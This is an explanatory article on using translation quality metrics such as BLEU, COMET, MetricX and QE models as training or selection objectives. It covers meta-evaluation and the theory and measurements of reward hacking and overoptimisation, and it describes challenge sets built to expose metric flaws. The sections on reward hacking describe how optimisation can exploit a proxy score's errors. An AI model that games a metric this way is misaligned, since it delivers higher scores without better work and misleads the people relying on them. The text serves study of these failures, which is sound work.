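# Machine translation quality metrics as training objectives

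## How translations are scored and how a score becomes an objective

A machine translation metric is a program that scores the quality of a translation. For most of their history, metrics were used only to compare translation systems without paying people to read the output. Developers now also use them to choose which of several translations a user receives, or train the translation model to raise the metric's score. The metric is then the objective, and its errors can do more harm. An occasional overrated sentence matters little in a comparison of two systems built without the metric, but a program that searches many translations for the highest score may well return that sentence.

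### Kinds of metric

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds yearly competitions, called shared tasks, for translation systems and for metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a metric does with an example in which the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and the translation gets a score of 25%.

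The oldest metrics still in use count overlap with a reference, a trusted translation usually written by a person. BLEU, from 2002, counts how many of the translation's n-grams (runs of one to four words) also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. chrF does much the same with runs of characters, so "speaks" earns partial credit against "speak". Both scales run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The bad translation above shares two of its four words and one of its three word pairs with the reference. A correct but freer version, "Italian isn't a language we speak", shares three of its six words and none of its five word pairs. The wrong translation therefore ties on words and scores higher on word pairs. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare the vectors that a language model assigns to words, so near-synonyms also earn credit.

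A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings. COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and computes a score from them, roughly between 0 and 1, where higher is better. BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. MetricX instead predicts a penalty from 0 (no errors) to 25, so lower is better.

Quality estimation (QE) metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, score a translation against its source text without needing a reference translation. They use the same scales as COMET and MetricX. A new text has no trusted translation to compare against, so a QE metric is often the only kind that can score the output immediately.

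Error-span metrics mark the faulty parts of a translation and also give an overall score. In the example, such a metric should mark "I" and "Spanish". xCOMET, the best known, comes in versions of 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters and can score a translation against the source, a reference or both. Its marks match human ones only roughly. *In the Blind* (2026) tested xCOMET on 542 top-rated WMT25 documents that each contained at least one human-marked error. xCOMET recovered 45.8% of the human-marked spans, and only 19.8% of its marks fell on a human-marked span.

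The newest kind of metric is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a translation. GEMBA-v2, for instance, prompts GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt sets the scale, usually 0 to 100 with higher better. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) uses a judge of this kind, TransRubric, which lists each issue with its type and severity before giving the score. Some judges pick the better of two translations instead of giving a score. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to ignore the order and length of the two candidates, since either could bias the choice.

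The last column below gives the average scores that *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports for ordinary translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model of that time. The paper multiplies scores on 0-to-1 scales by 100, as many papers do.

| Metric | Input besides the translation | Scale | Better | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (per sentence) | reference | 0 to 100 | higher | 26.4 |
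| chrF | reference | 0 to 100 | higher | 57.2 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | about 0 to 1 | higher | 85.2 |
| BLEURT | reference | about 0 to 1 | higher | 77.3 |
| MetricX-23 | reference | 0 to 25 | lower | 1.58 |
| CometKiwi-22 | source | about 0 to 1 | higher | 77.5 |
| MetricX-QE | source | 0 to 25 | lower | 1.16 |
| xCOMET-XXL | source, reference or both | 0 to 1 | higher | 82.3 |
| Language model as judge | source, sometimes a reference | usually 0 to 100 | higher | not measured |

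The rows all describe the same translations, so a 77.5 from CometKiwi is no worse than an 85.2 from COMET. Within a row, how large a difference must be to matter depends on the metric. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be for 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. The threshold was 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, and 0.017 for COMET-22, which uses a 0-to-1 scale.

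### Human ratings

A learned metric takes its standard of quality from the ratings in its training data, and WMT has collected ratings in several ways. Direct assessment (DA) asks a rater for a single number from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks an expert to mark every error, with a category and a severity, and the score follows by arithmetic:

$$\text{MQM penalty} = 5 \times \text{major errors} + 1 \times \text{minor errors}$$

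One major and two minor errors give a score of 7. Some papers report this as a penalty, where lower is better, and others as −7, where higher is better. WMT26 (2026) applied a similar rule to the error spans that metrics mark. The score starts at 100 and drops by 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of zero. The same three errors give a score of 85.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error categories. The rater marks major and minor errors, then rates the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. The WMT25 guidance described 33 as flawed and 66 as good. The ESA score is the slider value alone; the rater marks errors first so that they look closely at the translation.

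Human raters vary a great deal in how closely they examine translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists re-rate English–Russian translations from WMT24 without time pressure. The linguists spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment (here, a paragraph) and marked 4.66 errors, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the WMT raters. The linguists also used a more detailed rating form, which might explain part of the gap. But a second group, chosen more carefully than the WMT raters and using the ordinary ESA form, marked 3.34 errors per segment, so most of the difference seems to come from the raters and the time they took. A network trained on hurried ratings cannot learn from them about errors the raters did not mark.

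Raters also disagree with each other. WMT26 switched to contrastive ESA, in which a rater scores several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) tested this on English–Japanese translations from ten sources, one of them a human translator. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. That gap is still large, since the average scores of the best and worst sources differed by only about 19 points. Averaging over many segments removes most of this noise when the aim is to rank systems, but a single rating of a single translation is still an unreliable target.

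Developers train metrics on these ratings by regression, adjusting the network until its scores come close to the raters' scores. COMET-22 was trained on DA ratings of WMT systems from 2017 to 2019 and on one other collection. MetricX-25 was trained on DA and MQM ratings from 2015 to 2023, first on DA scores rescaled to a common mean and spread, then on a mixture of MQM penalties and DA scores converted to the 0-to-25 range. xCOMET was trained on MQM error spans. ESA ratings are a recent addition, and the list of past data offered to WMT26 participants includes them only for 2025.

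### Agreement with people

Researchers check a metric by meta-evaluation, which measures how well its scores agree with human ratings on a fixed set of translations. Segment-level agreement concerns single translations of a sentence or paragraph. System-level agreement concerns how translation systems compare when each system's scores are averaged over the whole test set.

The simplest system-level measure is pairwise accuracy. Take n systems, and let system i have the average metric score m<sub>i</sub> and the average human rating h<sub>i</sub>, with the sign of any penalty flipped so that higher is better for both. Then

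$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } i<j \text{ with } (m_i - m_j)(h_i - h_j) > 0}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. Four systems make six pairs, so a metric that orders five of them as the raters do has an accuracy of 0.83. Random ordering would give about 0.5. Because pairwise accuracy counts a tiny difference between systems the same as a large one, WMT has moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the statistical certainty that one system beats the other under the metric with the certainty under the human ratings. A metric loses credit if it separates two systems with high certainty when the raters could hardly tell them apart.

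The same counting works at segment level, on pairs of translations of one source text. The Tencent team took 217 source texts with three translations each, which gives 651 pairs. TransRubric's ranking matched the expert-revised ratings on 59.9% of them. Ten professional annotators, scored in the same way, averaged 54.7%, even though the experts had built the revised ratings from those annotators' scores. Telling which of two translations of the same text is better is hard, and a metric has to do it when it picks from a pool of candidates.

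The other common measure is Pearson correlation, which takes the size of differences into account:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

Here i runs over translations, and the bars mark averages. The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Over a whole test set, r partly reflects how well a metric separates difficult source texts from easy ones. DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, avoid this by correlating the score differences between translations of the same source, a measure they call Pairwise Difference Pearson.

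In WMT25, language models led at system level but did badly at segment level. GPT-4.1 reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849, against 0.789 for chrF, 0.709 for COMET-22 and 0.526 for CometKiwi-22, but on single segments it scored 0.489, below chrF's 0.554. A year later, language models were ahead on both. In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces for eight language directions, Gemini 3.6 Flash has a segment-level correlation of 0.736 and a system-level accuracy of 0.924, compared with 0.610 and 0.862 for COMET-22 and 0.426 and 0.724 for CometKiwi-22. Some of the difference between the two years may come from changes in the evaluation, because the organisers changed the segment-level measure and WMT26 replaced references translated from scratch with edited machine output or synthetic ones. Such figures also do not show how a metric behaves once someone optimises for it.

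### Four routes from score to objective

A developer can turn a score into an objective in four ways, which differ in how directly the score affects the final translation.

Filtering training data is the least direct way to optimize for a metric. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences, many of which are gathered from the web and badly matched. A QE metric scores each pair, and the developer discards those below some threshold. If the metric overrates a certain kind of bad pair, more of those pairs stay in the training data, though the other pairs dilute their effect.

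In QE reranking, the metric acts on the output. The translation model produces a pool C of different candidates for one source text x, usually by random sampling, and a program keeps the candidate y with the highest QE score q:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; q(x, y)$$

Kovacs and colleagues used pools of 128 candidates. The translation model itself stays as it was.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also picks from a pool, but with a metric that needs a reference. No reference exists for a new text, so the candidates stand in for one another. Each candidate receives a metric score u against every other candidate, and the one with the best average wins:

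$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{y' \in C,\; y' \neq y} u(y, y')$$

The name comes from decision theory, where risk is expected loss. The candidates are samples from the translation model's own probabilities, so the average estimates how well a translation would score against whatever the model considers a likely rendering. (Some versions also score each candidate against itself. With a metric that gives every exact match the same mark, this leaves the winner unchanged.)

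Suppose the Italian sentence from above has three candidates, and a metric on a 0-to-100 scale gives these invented scores:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "We don't speak Italian." | – | 92 | 40 | 66 |
| B: "We do not speak Italian." | 90 | – | 38 | 64 |
| C: "I don't speak Spanish!" | 42 | 36 | – | 39 |

Candidate A wins with an average of (92 + 40)/2 = 66. It wins because it resembles the rest of the pool, and two candidates with the same mistake would have raised each other's averages in the same way. If the metric were insensitive to errors in the names of languages and gave C 80 against A and 76 against B, with the other scores unchanged, C would win with an average of 78, a higher winning score for a worse translation.

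MBR decoding takes more computation than reranking. For a pool of 128 candidates, reranking needs 128 QE scores, while MBR decoding needs 128 × 127 = 16,256 comparisons. The metric in the MBR sum doesn't have to be one that expects a real reference. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026) use a QE metric that compares two candidates directly, and report that this reduces the computation needed for the comparisons with negligible loss.

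The most direct way to turn a score into an objective is to use it as a reward when training the translation model. Training changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring translations become more probable, which affects every text the model translates afterwards. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, does this with a QE model as a stand-in for human preferences. Applying the method to some of a multilingual model's languages improved all of them, and human evaluation confirmed the improvements.

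A rise in the score can also reflect exploitation, meaning that it comes from the metric's errors and not from better translation, as when candidate C won. The risk depends largely on optimisation pressure, which is how hard the developer selects or trains for the score. Selecting from 1,000 candidates applies more pressure than selecting from three, and training applies more as it moves the model further from where it started. Enough pressure may lead to overoptimisation, in which the metric still rises while quality by human judgement falls. The metric being optimised cannot reveal this by itself, and related metrics may share its errors, a problem known as metric interference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding.

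This leaves two questions for anyone choosing a metric as an objective. Which properties of a metric predict that optimisation will exploit it? What evidence would be enough to certify a metric as a reward, given that the usual evidence is agreement with human ratings of existing translations?

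## Theory: what selection does to an imperfect score

The quality gained by keeping the highest-scoring candidate depends on how closely scores follow quality, both across the pool and among the few top-scoring candidates. Correlation with human ratings mostly reflects the first. A short calculation shows how much quality correlation alone can add, and how one rare error can cancel the gain.

### The best of n candidates

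Take one source text and all the translations that a model might sample for it. Let M be a translation's metric score and Q its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from their averages over those translations. If M and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, quality splits into a part that the metric tracks and a part that it misses:

$$Q = rM + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of M. QE reranking draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest M. Z has no influence on that choice, so its average for the winner is zero, and therefore

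$$\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{winner}}] = m(n), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{winner}}] = r\,m(n)$$

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. It is about 1.4 for 8 candidates, 2.6 for 128 and 3.2 for 1,024. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, derive the same result for a simplified reward model. They also show that m(n) stays below √(2 log n) and approaches it in large pools, so each further gain needs many more candidates.

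With r = 0.3 and 128 candidates, selection raises the metric score by 2.6 standard deviations and quality by 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.78. With a perfect metric, quality would rise by the full 2.6. The metric gain therefore overstates the quality gain more than threefold. Quality still improves on average, and it keeps improving as the pool grows, but about one in five selected candidates is worse than the average candidate.

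Translation meets these assumptions only partly. The r in the formula is the correlation among candidates for one source text, which can be much lower than the correlation over a whole test set. Normality is a rough approximation, since most metrics have a maximum score and a model often samples the same translation twice. The normality assumption matters most at the top of the range, where it implies that a higher score predicts better quality as reliably among the best-scoring 0.1% of candidates as among average ones.

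### One rare flaw

Suppose the metric has a correlation of 0.50 with quality, except that one candidate in 1,000 contains a flaw that raises its metric score by 4 standard deviations and lowers its quality by 2. (The numbers are invented.) A variable that is 1 for flawed candidates and 0 for the rest has variance v = 0.001 × 0.999, and the overall correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{0.5 - 8v}{\sqrt{(1+16v)(1+4v)}} \approx \frac{0.492}{1.010} \approx 0.49$$

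The change would hardly affect a meta-evaluation. But the chance that a pool of n candidates contains a flawed one is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which grows quickly with n, and a flawed candidate usually outscores the rest of its pool. The table shows the consequences, with scores and quality in standard deviations above the average unflawed candidate.

| Candidates | Pool contains the flaw | Flawed candidate wins | Winner's average metric score | Winner's average quality | Quality if the flaw did not exist |
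|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 6% | 6% | 2.45 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 128 | 12% | 11% | 2.77 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 54% | 3.97 | −0.17 | 1.62 |

As the pool grows from 64 to 1,024 candidates, the metric score keeps rising while quality falls below that of a random pick, a pattern called overoptimisation. A metric with a correlation of 0.50 and no such flaw would have gained 1.62 from the largest pool. Two metrics with nearly equal correlations can thus differ greatly in how far they can be exploited. Human ratings may not reveal the difference, because a test set of 1,000 rated translations contains one flawed translation on average, and more than a third of such sets contain none.

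The same reasoning works without normal distributions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe each candidate by its metric quantile u, so that u = 0.99 means a score above 99% of what the model would produce. If q(u) is the average quality at that quantile, the winner's average quality is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weight nu<sup>n−1</sup> concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. With 128 candidates, 72% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall as n rises only if q decreases somewhere. They also prove that a defect confined to the top share δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise relates the chance of finding a rare exploit to its base probability and the number of draws.

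These results assume little more than independent samples, so they apply directly to QE reranking. They fit MBR decoding less well because each candidate's score depends on the rest of the pool.

Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, none of them translation, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller pool would help about as well as their own measure of the top scores. Correlation may therefore be a better guide in practice than the invented flaw suggests, though a pool of 32 will rarely contain an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

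### When no optimisation can do harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy, a score that stands in for the true reward, is safe however hard one optimises it. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a policy assigns probabilities to actions. A translation model is a policy whose actions are words or pieces of words. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

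The argument assumes that a policy's value is its average reward, which is a weighted sum of the rewards for different outcomes. It also assumes that the available policies include every small adjustment of the probabilities around some starting point. Under these assumptions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. If the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently, possibly by tying policies that the true reward separates, but a given metric may not be one.

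A metric can violate the condition even if it ranks every single translation correctly. Suppose three translations of a sentence have these values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric score | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| True quality | 100 | 80 | 0 |

A model that always produces B averages 50 on the metric and 80 in quality. A model that produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 60 on both. Training that moves from the first model to the second raises the metric by 10 points and lowers quality by 20. Reranking with the same metric does no harm because it always keeps the best candidate in the pool. A training reward therefore has to get the differences in quality between translations right, as well as their order.

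Translation comes close to meeting both premises. Training usually maximises an average score, and a neural network can shift its output probabilities gradually, although a network of fixed size can't set each probability separately. The theorem's weak point is its strict definition, under which one harmful pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem shows that practically no metric can be certified as completely safe, but it doesn't establish how likely or how large the damage is.

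### Correlation and error under the starting model

A weaker demand is that optimisation should not leave the model worse than it was. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in quality. For translation, with changes in standard deviations under the starting model, it reads

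$$\Delta Q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta M - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The χ² divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the average ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new model's outputs, minus 1. The proof uses the mismatch M − rQ, which has variance 1 − r² under the starting model. A shift of size χ² can change the mismatch's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any metric gain beyond that amount must come from quality.

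Best-of-n selection has a χ² of (n−1)²/(2n−1), so the guarantee is easy to calculate for normally distributed metric scores. With r = 0.5 and three candidates, the metric gain is 0.85 and the subtracted term is 0.77, which guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.14. With six candidates, the subtracted term (1.31) exceeds the metric gain (1.27), so a correlation of 0.5 guarantees improvement only for pools of up to five. With 128 candidates, the metric gain is 2.6 and the subtracted term is 6.9. Larger pools may still improve quality, as they do in the normal case, but the correlation alone is not enough to guarantee it.

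Translation suits the theorem in one respect, because a translation model gives one output and then receives one score. This avoids the complications that Laidlaw and colleagues treat for agents acting over many steps. The correlation r is harder to obtain, because it must be measured on the starting model's own output. Published correlations usually come from many different systems and from noisy human ratings. A developer could collect ratings of the starting model's output, but would have to do so again for each new starting model.

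The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize distance from the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a chatbot, using a large reward model to represent true quality and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the large reward model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94.

Low average error, like high correlation, does not guarantee that a metric is safe to optimise. Suppose a metric is exact on 99% of a model's translations but gives 100 points to the other 1%, whose true quality is 0. Its average error is only 1 point. Yet 72% of pools of 128 translations contain at least one of these bad translations, and training could raise the average score to 100 by making the model produce nothing else. Regret, the gap between the quality a model could have reached and the quality it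 ends up with, would then be close to the whole scale. The average error was small only because the starting model rarely produced the bad translations, and optimisation makes them common.

More training data for the metric helps only if it covers such cases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a theorem by Zhu and colleagues on rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. In their linear model, a policy trained on the learned reward can fail even though that reward converges on the true one. Training on a pessimistic version of the reward, which marks down uncertain estimates, succeeds if the data cover the relevant outputs. COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings of past WMT systems, which may not cover what a model would produce after training against the metric.

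### The size of the errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy score as true quality plus an error and ask how often extreme errors occur. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Very high scores then come mostly from huge errors, so they contain almost no information about quality. Suppose a developer filters training data by keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to the original average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, average quality keeps increasing, provided that quality has no upper limit.

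They also prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, a penalty on distance may give no protection. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π is the trained model, π₀ the starting model and y an output. A policy can produce enormously overrated outputs so rarely that the divergence stays near zero, and still reach any average proxy score one likes.

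Translation metrics largely avoid this failure because their scores mostly stay within or close to a fixed range, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it. They also found that scores sampled from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails.

The theory's reassuring result also assumes that a metric's errors are independent of quality. Translation metrics fit this assumption badly because their errors depend on the kind of translation being scored. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, only mediocre outputs receive noisy scores, and the noise is normally distributed and averages zero. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs, and quality can't rise more than one standard deviation above average, however strict the selection.

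Gui and colleagues go further, assuming that quality is limited to a fixed range. If errors are normally distributed and equally variable at every quality level, selection approaches the best possible quality. If errors vary most among the worst outputs, selection ends up with the worst possible quality, below that of a random pick. One of their simulated scores failed in this way even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A translation metric would be at risk if its errors varied most on bad translations, which is plausible for a network trained on few of them.

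Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. They report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. The simulation by Gui and colleagues suggests that this cannot hold for every kind of dependence.

### The measured curve

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at the necessary scale were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its preferences provided the training data for smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against the proxies, both by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the large model's score. It rose and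 then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in true reward, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 3.9 for 128 candidates and 5.9 for 1,024. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it held for pools of up to 60,000.

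The term αd describes the normal case, since m(n) and d both grow roughly like √log n, and the term with β describes the additional loss. As Gao and colleagues point out, quality can never fall if it is normally distributed and the noise is normal and independent of it. They attribute most of the loss to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. In best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 128 candidates, quality would return to its starting level only at about 14 million, so reranking moves along its curve slowly as candidates are added. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training can soon go much further. But the two methods use KL divergence so differently that equal values do not mean equal optimisation pressure.

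Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the loss. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Dropping the explicit metric therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

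Yu and colleagues replaced the stand-in for human judgement with answers that a program can check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n selection peaked at 79.3% and was 71.5% with 512 candidates. They then penalised responses that differed from typical output, as measured by a small network trained on such output. This raised the peak to 82.6% and accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1%.

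*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a condition for the pool size at which true reward peaks. In the notation above, it is the n at which the slope of V(n) is zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

A developer could use this to choose a pool size, but would first need to know q(u), the true quality at each metric quantile. For translation, that requires human ratings of the candidates with the highest metric scores.

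The newest refinement adds the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log N_{\text{comp}},\, K)}$$

where N<sub>comp</sub> is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log N<sub>comp</sub>, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. They proved the law for normally distributed rewards and tested its dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons and pools of up to 8,192 responses. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the truth. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. It also makes data a slow cure, because doubling √(log N<sub>comp</sub>) means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

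Unlike these proxies, a translation metric usually learns from ratings rather than comparisons, and from the output of many systems rather than one. The same rise and fall appears when developers train translation models on metrics, but the constants found for chatbots and mathematics problems can't be used to choose a safe pool size or training length for COMET or MetricX.

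## Challenge sets and texts built to fool a metric

A flaw that occurs once in 1,000 translations barely affects the results of a meta-evaluation, but it can determine which candidate a metric ranks first in a large pool. Researchers use challenge sets to test how a metric treats a particular flaw. A challenge set is a collection of translation pairs, written or generated so that one translation is good and the other deliberately contains the flaw. Researchers then check which one the metric scores higher.

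### Building and scoring a challenge set

This invented item tests for a changed number:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Il treno parte alle 18:40 dal binario 3. |
| Reference | The train leaves at 18:40 from platform 3. |
| Good translation | The train departs from platform 3 at 18:40. |
| Flawed translation | The train departs from platform 8 at 18:40. |

A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. Even a simple count of shared words passes here. The good translation shares seven of its eight words and four of its seven word pairs with the reference, while the flawed one shares six words and three pairs. But if the flawed translation had been "The train leaves at 18:40 from platform 8," it would have shared seven words and six pairs. The platform would be just as wrong, but an overlap metric would score this version higher than the good translation. The pass rate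 therefore depends on how the builder phrased both translations as well as on the error, so pass rates from different challenge sets are hard to compare.

With C passes and F failures, a common summary is a variant of Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{C - F}{C + F}$$

A metric that passes 80 items out of 100 gets 0.6, and one that scores at random gets about 0. If ties count as failures, a metric that always gives the same score with or without the changed number gets −1, and so does one that always scores the wrong platform higher. These two faults have very different effects when the metric is optimised. If changed numbers don't affect the score, they stay about as common among the selected translations as in the candidate pool, but if they raise it, they become more common, and increasingly so as the pool grows. Some studies instead report the average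 score difference between good and flawed translations, which separates the two cases.

Much of this work happens at WMT, which runs challenge sets as a contest in three rounds. Participants called Breakers submit test items. The Builders, who develop metrics, then score these items along with the ordinary test data, and the Breakers analyse the scores. An item can have several references or none, and only QE metrics can score items without a reference. For 2026, WMT invited sets for three tasks: marking errors, scoring segments and recognising segments that contain no error. The last task also tests for false alarms, which would not show up in a set made only of flawed translations.

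### Sets from 2022 to 2024

ACES, first published in 2022, is the broadest of the older sets. It has about 36,000 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error, from altered characters to mistakes that only real-world knowledge can reveal. Its builders advised metric developers to combine metrics with different strengths, and to give more weight to the source and less to surface overlap with the reference. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) applied the set to the metrics submitted to WMT23 and found no clear winner.

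DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues also published in 2022, has 31,000 English examples translated from ten languages. Each example pairs a translation with a flawed version that differs from it in one of 35 ways. Learned metrics did much better than metrics based on string overlap, but each responded weakly to some kinds of error. BERTScore was sensitive to untranslated words but largely missed changes of gender, while COMET was far more sensitive to a repeated word than to a change in verb aspect (the difference between "she wrote" and "she was writing").

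The Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC), which began in 2023, covers poor translations in general. Systems submitted to WMT are mostly good, so the usual meta-evaluation contains little evidence about how a metric behaves on poor ones. This behaviour matters for optimisation. In the simulation by Gui and colleagues, selection ended with the worst outputs because the score's errors varied most there. MSLC adds output from low- and medium-quality systems so that developers can check whether a metric still ranks translations sensibly when many of them are bad.

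### The 2025 round

WMT25 received four challenge sets, whose sizes and results Lavie and colleagues summarise.

| Challenge set | Language pairs | Items | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | 3 | 3,326 | translations that start well and then drift |
| GAMBIT+ | 33 | 289,443 | masculine and feminine versions of one translation |
| MSLC25 | 2 | 369 | poor output, empty strings, wrong or mixed languages |
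| SSA-MTE | 11 | 12,769 | human-rated translations involving African languages |

CoDrift tests for a failure that its builders had noticed in QE metrics, which can give a high score to a translation that begins faithfully and then continues with fluent text unrelated to the source. A language model produced several such continuations for each source sentence, varying in length and in how close they stayed to the topic. CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy, another QE metric, often gave them high scores. Lavie and colleagues describe the failure as recurring but do not give a rate for each metric. Of the four sets, this one bears most directly on optimisation, because language models used as translators do sometimes add unrequested text. A developer who reranks their output with a QE metric can expect some candidates to drift in this way.

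GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias. Its source texts are in English, Turkish or Finnish and mention a person's occupation without specifying gender. Each comes with two translations into a language with grammatical gender, identical except that one is masculine and the other feminine. An unbiased metric would score both almost equally. All ten metrics analysed showed a statistically significant difference, but with so many items even a trivial gap would be significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The average normalised gap was over 100% for UvA-MT's metric and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for the Polycand and Polyic metrics. Most metrics scored the masculine version higher overall, though the feminine version often scored higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

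Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a pool enlarges such a preference. Suppose that half the candidates are masculine and half feminine, that scores within each half follow the same normal distribution, and that the metric then adds half a standard deviation (an invented figure) to every masculine candidate. With one candidate of each kind, the masculine version scores highest 64% of the time. With 64 of each, a masculine version scores highest 79% of the time, even though the translation model produces both forms equally often.

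The small third set, *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), continues the landscape challenge, mainly with Japanese–Chinese news. Besides poor translations, it covers corner cases, including an empty source, an empty translation, text in the wrong language and English spelling variants. Some metrics gave unexpected scores to the empty strings. A translation model can produce an empty output at any time, so if a metric rates an empty translation above a clumsy one, training on that metric will favour returning nothing for difficult sentences.

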